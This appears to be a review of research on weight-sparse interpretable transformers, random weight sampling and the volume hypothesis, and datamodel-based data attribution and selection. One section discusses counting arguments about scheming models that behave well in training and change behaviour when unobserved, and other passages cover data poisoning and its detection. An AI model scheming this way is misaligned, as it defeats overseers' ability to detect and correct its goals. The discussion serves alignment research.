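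Graphics processors get most of their speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights are scattered, so the fast units can't skip the zeros between them. The slower units can, but they are so much slower that they only finish sooner once fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero.

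Training requires additional computation and memory. The program has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and early experiments that kept only the most important averages gave worse results. The network is also dense or nearly dense for much of the first half of training.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues call these engineering problems tractable and suggest several improvements. They still think such models cannot match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on purpose-built chips. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring to carry a number from any place in memory to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. They conclude that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

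This method's developers state more clearly than those of any other method in this report that it is unfit for training frontier models. In the short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls the need to train new models a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

The argument applies to networks whose nonzero weights are scattered without any pattern. Existing chips can speed up networks in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but by at most a factor of two, and half the weights in these networks are still nonzero.

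The compute needed to train sparse models also limits the research. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, so a sparse model of similar ability would need roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ at the present ratio of 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model. The plan to build interpretable models up to GPT-3's level depends on making the method much more efficient. A year after the original paper, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

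### Does pruning find the model's own circuits?

For the replication *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained three two-layer sparse models on simple stories. All three had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of the three did on a third task. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found that they often worked differently from the full models.

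One of the tasks was to choose the right pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for this, but pruning still produced one with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a pruned circuit's accuracy is weak evidence that the original model contains that circuit if pruning can also produce accurate circuits for tasks the model never learned.

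Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. Another detected questions only after pruning. An attention head that attended mainly to the name in the full model attended evenly to the whole sentence in the pronoun circuit.

The most worrying test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached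 the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender sentences, which means they had adopted the wrong rule.

Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning examples would probably fix this case. The general problem is harder because a researcher who doesn't yet understand a model may not know which examples would distinguish between the possible rules. Logic-gate networks showed that several circuits can fit the same behaviour, but here the full model's answers show that some of the circuits are wrong.

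### How a search can invent a circuit

One possible cause is that the network rescales its activations before answering. If hundreds of nodes each push slightly towards the right answer and pruning removes most of them, the rescaling amplifies the few that remain. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling can't be the whole problem.

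In a reply, a researcher working on a different way to break networks into parts suggested that the search exploits nodes whose effects normally cancel out. For example, if one node raises the logit for "is" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, they have no net effect in the full model. Ablating only the second makes the model output "is", as the nonsense task requires. With thousands of nodes, a search can find combinations that give almost any answer.

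Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test of faithfulness. It requires that the result stay the same when a node deemed irrelevant in the explanation is given any value it takes on real text, or when two values deemed equivalent are swapped. They defended mean ablation partly by arguing that pushing a network into an unnatural state should usually harm its performance. That seems right for a circuit chosen in advance, but optimisation selects for the unusual cases in which the disturbance helps.

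Drori says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising, and show only that the pruning method is flawed. Even that conclusion is tentative, because Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, while the original experiments used mean ablation. Mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, but the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. The first person to reply, apparently from the original team, said that zero ablation had generally given them larger circuits, and called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

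The sixteenfold difference is now less certain because it depends on pruning both kinds of model. Sparse models may have smaller real circuits, or pruning may more easily produce spurious small ones in them. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a more faithful method. The string-closing circuit has better support than the average, since the researchers also checked its nodes by hand.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a much tougher test. If a set of components explains an output, the output should stay the same whichever of the other components you ablate, fully or partly. They train an adversary to look for the combination of ablations that changes the output most. This resembles the worst-case assumption in a compact proof, except that the adversary can miss the worst case. In the post announcing the paper, they say the adversary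 proved important for finding the right components, and that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks.

### Do dense models work the same way?

The bracket-counting circuit provides the best evidence that a sparse circuit can predict how a dense model behaves. The sparse model determines whether a list is nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over all the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, it closes the list with two brackets.

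Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, and the model closes the list too early. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full, unpruned model. They also caused the opposite error, where the model treats a flat list as nested, by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

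Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they too use some kind of average, but it doesn't show that they have the same circuit, since other mechanisms might fail in the same way. Because all these models were weak, the result provides little evidence about frontier models.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* that connect it to an existing dense model. A bridge before each attention layer and each layer of neurons translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran hybrids, which use one model for the early layers and the other for the rest, and pushed the hybrids' predictions towards the dense model's.

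A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In a pair of four-layer models, changing the sparse model's signal from "double quote" to "single quote" made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. Changing a signal for whether the line should end in a colon also shifted the dense model's output in the intended direction, but less strongly.

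The researchers describe this work as preliminary. They chose both nodes by hand, and they had trained the sparse model to imitate this particular dense model. The tests show that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form the bridge can reach, but they don't establish that it computes the answer through the same steps as the sparse model. Bridging a frontier model over all its training text would take too much compute, so the researchers suggest covering a narrow, important set of cases, such as deception or refusals.

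Another approach is to train an existing model further to make it sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for the attention layers and finds that the sparse circuits in GPT-2 share about 40 to 50 per cent of their structure with the dense ones. The extra training changed how the model works as well as removing unimportant connections. This is fine if people then use the sparse model, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what the original model does.

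### Getting sparse parts from a dense model

Researchers may be able to skip sparse training altogether. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take each dense weight matrix *W* and look for two sparse matrices *A* and *B* whose product is close to it:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers can ablate these units one at a time, as they would neurons.

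They did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small. The small errors added up, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion.

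Circuits from the two methods were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuits from the sparse-trained model did almost no harm, so those circuits weren't necessary for the behaviour. But both models kept nearly a third of their weights, so we can't infer from this comparison how the methods would do if the models kept only 1 in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also got good results on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

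Bushnaq and colleagues also start from a dense model, a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weights into simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. When Yan and colleagues tried this method on a single GPT-2 matrix, the replacement for the matrix was not accurate enough to compare circuits fairly, so they used a variant of the method.

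Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether researchers need new units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent activations using a few features at a time. This comparison may not set a very high standard, since Gao and colleagues point to earlier circuits made of such features that had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

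### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it can't show what the rest of the network does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to explain single weights across all kinds of text. They ablate a weight, collect the places where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write short programs that predict when the weight matters.

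Each guess about a weight is a program that selects the places in a text where the weight is predicted to matter. Turning the weight on only in those places should recover at least 75 per cent of the performance lost by turning it off everywhere, and turning it on only in the other places should recover no more than 25 per cent. The guess also has to hold up on ten fresh samples of text, and the program may not select most of the text.

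| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the explanations for several of these weights refer to numbers with one, two or three digits.

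These explanations describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the programs mostly check one or two neighbouring tokens. Still, the gap between sparse and dense models remained when the threshold or the language model writing the explanations changed. This gap is evidence for sparse training that doesn't rely on the pruning Drori criticised. The low figures for dense models are less informative, because nobody expects single weights to be the right units there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their procedure to frontier models once someone finds better units.

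### Testing other tools on a sparse model

A sparse model can also help test interpretability tools, because researchers know more about what the tools should find. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one by limiting activity instead of connections. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted 87 per cent of the time which new examples would activate it, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

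They then trained two popular tools on one layer to see which would recover its known neurons. *Transcoders*, which imitate how a layer turns inputs into outputs, matched the neurons' outputs with an average similarity of 0.71. Sparse autoencoders, which were trained only on the outputs, scored 0.47. The result is useful for choosing a tool for a larger model, but the test favours transcoders because the sparse layer, unlike a dense model's layers, has the same form as a transcoder.

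### Would cheaper sparsity help anyone else?

Gao and colleagues hope to reduce the compute needed with *sparse kernels*, low-level programs that skip the zeros. Even with a tenfold reduction, the method would need 10 to 100 times as much compute as dense training, so no company would choose it for a general product. The kernels could be more widely useful, because companies also remove weights from ordinary models to run them with less compute. But engineers have worked on that problem for years for commercial reasons, and interpretability researchers would probably add little.

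The researchers are also interested in combining sparse weights with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. AI developers already use this design because it lets a model grow without a matching increase in compute. It could reduce the compute needed for very wide sparse models, but the nonzero weights within each subnetwork would still be scattered, so the hardware problem would remain.

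Limiting the number of active neurons may be easier to make practical than limiting the number of connections. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small five-layer models on children's stories and estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers by much more than that, so the researchers suggest that readable models might not have to perform worse. If the result holds for much larger models, this kind of sparse model would become practical, but the immediate gain would be in readability, with ability staying about the same.

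So far, most of the useful ideas have moved from capability research into this work, not the other way. Yan and colleagues took their factorisation from work on compressing models, and the original training method builds on a large literature about sparse networks. Their more efficient version weakens the claim that nobody can extract a practical method from the experiment. But the efficiency gain is in finding circuits, and anyone who wanted to compress a model could already use the earlier work.

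Spillover is more likely to come from success. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls the project a "very ambitious bet" and hopes for more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which might be easier to put into production. It also wants tools that make future systems easier to debug. Engineers could use such tools to find out why a model deceives its users or why it is bad at programming.

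## Finding networks by guessing weights at random

All the trained networks in the previous sections were trained with gradient descent. A researcher can instead draw every weight at random, check whether the network fits the training examples, and start again if it doesn't. This *guess-and-check* method is useless for building a product, but it can help explain why ordinary training works.

A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in a vast number of ways, many of which fail on new examples. Training by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) still tends to find a network that does well on new examples. This may be because of the path SGD takes through the space of possible weights. According to the *volume hypothesis*, the path matters much less, because networks that do well on new examples fill most of the region that fits the training data, so almost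 any search for weights that fit the data would find one.

### The link to scheming

A *scheming* model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. An honest model could earn the same training score, so whether developers get a schemer depends partly on which of many equally high-scoring models training tends to produce. Because people understand these tendencies so poorly, Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, treated two cases separately. Under *high path dependence*, the result depends heavily on the route a particular training run takes. Under *low path dependence*, different runs end with much the same kind of model, and the question is which kind that will be.

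Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a *counting argument*. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. By that count there are more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

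Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 sums. There are 100 million sums with 19,999 possible answers each, and almost every way of filling in the missing answers gets nearly all of them wrong. If every way were equally likely, the network would fail on new sums, but in practice such networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. They object that its results depend on how you divide up the outcomes.

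Guessing weights at random gives equal probability to equal volumes of weight space, and one function can occupy vastly more of that space than another. The volume hypothesis is therefore also a counting argument, but it counts weights instead of functions. If it is right, Belrose and Pope have refuted a bad way of counting, and anyone arguing that schemers are likely would have to show that they take up more volume than non-schemers, which nobody has measured.

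### Why good solutions might take up more space

Suppose you can change each weight of one solution twice as far as each weight of another before the loss rises. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) explains that the first solution then fills 2ᴺ times as much volume, where *N* is the number of weights. For a network with 10,000 weights, that factor has about 3,000 digits. Many small regions containing the same kind of solution can also add up to a large volume.

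Simple functions have an advantage here because a small network can sit inside a large one in many ways. If the large network barely uses a neuron's output, for example, the weights leading into that neuron can take almost any value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this idea into a proof for ordinary continuous weights. They considered a network of width *W* and depth *D*, drawn uniformly from all those that fit *n* training examples. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* would explain the data, the large network's error on new examples is at most about

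*wdWD*/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Take a network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, and data that a network 10 wide and 3 deep could explain. The top of the fraction is 300,000, against roughly 10 million weights in the large network. The guarantee still tells you nothing until there are more than 300,000 examples, so it can't account for results from small datasets. Madhow and Wang also proved that the random network can do well when some training labels are wrong, even though it has to reproduce the wrong ones.

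### How often training and guessing reach the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for a function *f* and a training set *S*:

- *P*_SGD(*f* | *S*) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights and stopping when the network fits *S*, ends at a network that computes *f*.
- *P*_B(*f* | *S*) is the probability that a network computes *f* if you draw its weights at random and keep only networks that fit *S*.

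If 100 out of a million guesses fit the data, and 60 of those compute the same function, *P*_B for that function is about 60 per cent. In general, for any function that fits,

*P*_B(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*),

where *P*(*f*) is the share of all random networks that compute *f* and *P*(*S*) is the share that fit the data. The bottom of the fraction is the same for every function, so any preference among them must already exist in the untrained network.

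In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They trained the network a million times, and drew a million samples to estimate *P*_B.

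The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under random sampling. Under each method, a few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible functions makes three or fewer mistakes on the test images, so random sampling must be very strongly biased towards accurate functions to produce such low errors. The two methods' probabilities also correlated well for other optimisers and for pictures of clothes, and a little less closely for film reviews.

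However, nobody guessed weights at random until a network fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues instead estimated *P*_B with a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly only if their layers are infinitely wide. Their comparison is good evidence that SGD behaves like this idealised form of random sampling on these tasks, but it doesn't show how well the Gaussian process describes networks of ordinary width.

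### Sixteen images and 65,536 guesses

Literally guessing weights is feasible only with very little data. If each guess labels images as randomly as a coin toss, it takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries on average to label 16 images correctly, and each additional image doubles that number. With 32 images, it takes 4.3 billion. The odds for real random networks differ somewhat, partly because many networks give every image the same label, which can't be right for all of them when the examples are split evenly between two classes.

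In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that networks found by guessing weights at random did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. They used LeNet, an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and repeatedly redrew all the weights between −1 and 1 until the network fitted between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The good results from guessing were surprising because the same classifier can fit its training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong.

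Chiang and colleagues compared guessed networks with SGD-trained ones only when their training losses were similar, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. They also tried a method that changes one weight at a time, which can handle more examples, but they say those results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

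Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem, which was that SGD's accuracy depended on its starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNets trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guessing, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent on new images, and the guessed networks averaged 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that people normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

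Large starting weights produce large logits, so the loss is already close to zero once the network gets every training image right, and SGD stops improving the network. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change the network's answers. The original experiment had therefore compared guessing with a weakened version of SGD. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from guessed networks that already fitted the training data perfectly, and it improved almost all of them.

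They then made the networks wider, which improved the results of SGD but made little difference to guessing, so the benefit of width seems to come from the path SGD takes. Making the networks deeper hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or left its results unchanged, which they attribute to the architecture. Their tests used at most 32 images, and they point out that deep networks can do very well when data is plentiful.

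### More data narrows the gap

Pakman and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used very few images. Yang and colleagues (2026) had used much larger datasets and a technique from molecular physics, and found that typical low-loss networks often generalise at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD.

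To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ versions of it. They used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, rather than random guessing, to estimate how many versions have each combination of training and test accuracy. The program moves between versions by flipping the signs of a few weights at a time. Whenever it visits a combination, it raises its estimate of how common that combination is, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is. A network picked at random from those that get every training image right will almost certainly have the test accuracy that is most common among them.

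For the smallest classifier, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

They made 12 such comparisons, using three classifiers, two sets of images, and gradient descent with and without small batches. The gap shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 images, but grew again in four between 300 and 600. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of the shrinkage may also come from measuring the gap in percentage points, since two methods that both approach 100 per cent accuracy must end up close together. On MNIST, the randomly chosen version of the smallest classifier made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one with 30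 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On images of clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

The near-tie that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits the idea that the gap eventually closes, but it doesn't cleanly continue the trend because their networks had continuous weights and only two classes to separate. Pakman and colleagues had to use a special training method for two-valued weights, so their gaps may not carry over to ordinary networks. The effect of width is also unsettled. Wider random networks did slightly better in five of their six comparisons, contrary to what Peleg and Hein had found.

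Extending the table would be slow. The longest run took 645 hours, nearly four weeks, on a machine with several graphics processors.

### The volume around a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a network that SGD had already found, so they didn't have to search for one. They moved away from its weights in random directions, measured how far they could go before its outputs changed noticeably, and calculated the volume of the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of landing in that region at random to be about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 zeros for each weight.

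The true figure could be very different. A region in so many dimensions may be extremely long in a few directions that random measurements almost always miss, and the simplest version of the method gives an estimate that is millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved the method by favouring flatter directions, using information that common optimisers already store, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true figure. It also covers only the region around one set of weights, and many other regions could produce the same behaviour.

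Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, along with a "poisoned" copy that was also rewarded for doing badly on certain held-out images. The poisoned copy ended up in a smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They could detect this using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training, the poisoned copy had the larger region.

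They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that SGD samples networks that fit the data exactly in proportion to their volume, is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which broad region SGD ends up in, and that the details of SGD determine where it settles within that region.

### What this says about schemers

These experiments undermine the crudest counting argument, which assumes that every function that fits the data is equally likely. Before any training, random weights already produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others.

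These experiments provide much less evidence about whether training favours schemers, because they all judge networks by their answers on test examples similar to the training examples. A schemer would answer those correctly on purpose. Mingard and colleagues' definition would count a schemer and an honest model as the same function if they agreed on the 100 test inputs, however differently they behaved on other inputs. This also weakens the comparison with overfitting, because engineers could see overfitting in test scores and change their designs to reduce it, but a schemer's test scores would look fine.

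If volume favours simple functions, the question is whether scheming is simple. Carlsmith considers the argument that a schemer can have a very simple goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. Belrose and Pope answer that "simple" has no clear meaning here. They add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. The image experiments can't settle this, because their classifiers have no goals.

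A more relevant small experiment would use training data that two different rules fit equally well, then compare how often SGD and random sampling arrive at each rule. If the rates were similar across many tasks, alignment researchers would have some reason to estimate volumes for larger models. Even then, an accurate estimate of the share of volume occupied by schemers might not give the probability that SGD produces one, because in the tests with 16 to 600 images, SGD reliably found networks that were unusual among those that fit the data.

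Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming directly. The poisoned classifier is encouraging because its fault didn't show in its behaviour on the training images, but they had a normal copy to compare it with. A developer who suspected a new language model of scheming wouldn't have a version known not to scheme.

### Could this help anyone train models?

Nobody will train a commercial model by guessing its weights at random. Each extra yes-or-no example doubles the expected number of tries. With 10,000 examples, that number has about 3,000 digits, which is too large for a faster computer to help.

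The findings are easier to use than the method. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 images, which showed that it had weights that could do so, but SGD didn't find such weights when it had only a few images. They ask whether a better optimiser could find them, which might let developers get the same performance from smaller models. Mingard and colleagues suggest using their probabilities to look for better architectures. Scherlis and Belrose offer an explanation of why some popular optimisers generalise less well than plain SGD, and their volume estimate is fast enough to run on a real language model.

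All of these could lead to more capable AI, but each has a strong alternative. Engineers can compare two optimisers or architectures by training small models with each and measuring the loss, and optimisers designed to find flat regions already exist.

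## Retraining a model thousands of times to measure each training example

The random-guessing experiments kept the training data fixed and varied the weights. For their study of *datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues instead trained their roughly four million image classifiers on different subsets of two image collections. They wanted to find out which training images were responsible for a given answer, which is called *data attribution*. Within about two years, members of the same group had used a less computationally demanding version of the idea to match a language model's performance with half the training compute.

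### Why the answer requires retraining

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo of a dog. Similar photos in the training set may have helped, but resemblance doesn't show which examples the network learned from. The direct way to find out whether certain examples caused the answer is to retrain the network without them.

Removing one image at a time and retraining would take too many runs. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos that Ilyas and colleagues used most, has 50,000 training images, and each removal would need many runs because two runs on identical data can give different results depending on the random seed. Even then, the results could mislead. If the training set contains two nearly identical photos of the same dog, removing either one changes little because the other is still there.

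In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained each network on a random half of the images. Each image is missing from about half of the training sets, so every run provides evidence about all 50,000 images. Any two images are both missing from about a quarter of the training sets, which makes it possible to measure their joint effect.

For each *target* image, the researchers recorded every network's *margin*, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. A positive margin means a right answer. A datamodel predicts this margin from the list of training images alone:

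margin ≈ *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*s*₁ + *θ*₂*s*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if training image *i* is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and *θᵢ* is the predicted change in the margin from including that image. The formula doesn't take the content of the images as input.

### An example with three training images

Suppose the target is a photo of a dog, and the training set consists of another dog, a cat that looks rather like the target, and a lorry. Four training runs give these made-up results:

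| Training images | Margin on the target |
|---|---|
| Dog, cat, lorry | 2 |
| Dog, cat | 2 |
| Dog, lorry | 4 |
| Cat, lorry | −1 |

Leaving out the lorry changes nothing, so its weight is 0. Leaving out the cat raises the margin from 2 to 4, so its weight is −2. Leaving out the dog lowers the margin by 3, so its weight is +3. The constant *θ*₀ must then be 1. The datamodel predicts a margin of 1 + 3 = 4 for a network trained on the dog alone, which you can check by training one.

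With 50,000 weights and noisy results, nobody can solve for the weights by hand. Ilyas and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

average of (predicted margin − actual margin)² + *λ*(|*θ*₁| + … + |*θ*ₙ|).

The second term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that each answer depends on fairly few training images. Without this term, 300,000 networks gave worse predictions than 10,000 networks did with it.

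The same networks can be used for every target image, so one round of training produced datamodels for all 60,000 training and test images. The researchers trained 300,000 networks on random 50% subsets of CIFAR-10, 1.5 million on 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. Small subsets often leave out a whole group of similar images, which lets researchers measure the group's effect. Large subsets are better for finding the few images behind an unusual answer.

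### How well the predictions matched retraining

Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels by drawing new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each and averaging the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This is surprising because training involves hundreds of steps that interact in complicated ways, while the formula only adds up separate contributions. They admit they have little justification for expecting a linear formula to work.

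Testing the formula on random halves is the easiest test, since the researchers fitted it to subsets of the same kind. They also tested it by removing 10 to 1,280 images chosen for their likely effect on a particular target. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a set of satellite images.

Many answers depended on very little data. For about half of a sample of 300 test images, removing some 200 particular training images, or 0.4 per cent of the total, was enough to make networks get the answer wrong. For a fifth of the sample, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best rival method would have had to remove more than 600.

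### Uses for safety

A developer who finds that a model behaves badly would like to know which training data caused the behaviour. Datamodels identify that data directly for small classifiers, and the developer can confirm the result by retraining. They also help with *data poisoning*, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for half of the test images, mislabelling just 35 well-chosen training images would change the model's prediction. Other researchers have used datamodels to detect poisoned examples.

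Large weights also point to duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues showed people each CIFAR-10 test image next to the ten training images with the largest weights. For roughly 10 per cent of the test set, most viewers thought at least one of the ten came from the same scene. A network can get such test images right by remembering the matching training images, so scores on this popular benchmark partly measure memory.

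The retraining results mattered most to later research as a standard for judging attribution methods that need less computation. Researchers had often judged an attribution method by whether the training examples it picked out seemed relevant. Retraining let them check the method against the measured effects of training examples instead.

### A cheap method that passes the same test

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but often requiring far too much computation to be practical. Four of its five authors had worked on the original datamodels study, and the paper turns that study's test into a score for attribution methods, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). To calculate it, you retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, rank the subsets by the model's actual output on a target example, rank them again by the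 output the attribution method predicts, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

The score requires only 100 to 500 retrained networks, because computing it means checking predictions instead of fitting 50,000 weights. Later researchers could use it without repeating the original retraining runs.

Their own method, TRAK, has five steps:

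1. Treat the trained network as a linear function of its weights. Each training example then matters only through its *gradient*, the direction in which it pushes the weights.
2. Compress the gradients, which contain millions of numbers, with a random projection that roughly preserves how well they line up with one another.
3. Apply a standard statistical formula for how removing an example changes a simple linear classifier.
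4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets.
5. Set small scores to zero.

On average, TRAK predicted the effects of retraining about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK's last step comes from the datamodels study's finding that most training examples hardly affect a given answer. Park and colleagues also chose the cut-off for small scores by seeing which value gave the highest LDS, so in that sense they tuned TRAK to a target that came from the datamodels study.

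### Choosing what a language model reads

In *DsDm* (2024), Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry start from the idea that if you can predict how each example affects a model's performance, you can keep the examples that help. They write that earlier work had used datamodels mainly to make models more reliable, whereas they wanted better performance.

They started with C4, a large collection of web text, cut into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They used TRAK with four small language models of 125 million weights each to estimate how every piece would change the loss on three sets of test questions. Because the datamodel is linear, they could find the best selection simply by averaging each piece's effect over the questions and keeping the pieces predicted to lower the loss most.

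A 1.3-billion-weight model trained on the selected text did as well on average across 15 benchmarks as a 1.8-billion-weight model trained on randomly chosen C4 text with twice the compute. Common filters that look for text resembling Wikipedia or books did no better than random choice. Some of the most useful text looked like nonsense to people, so they probably would not have made the same selection by judging quality.

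The multiplier doesn't include the compute used to choose the text. By a rough calculation, running four small models over all of C4 takes about three times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-weight model once. The method therefore saves compute overall only if developers reuse the scores or train much larger models, as Engstrom and colleagues expect them to. They didn't test it on models close to the frontier at the time.

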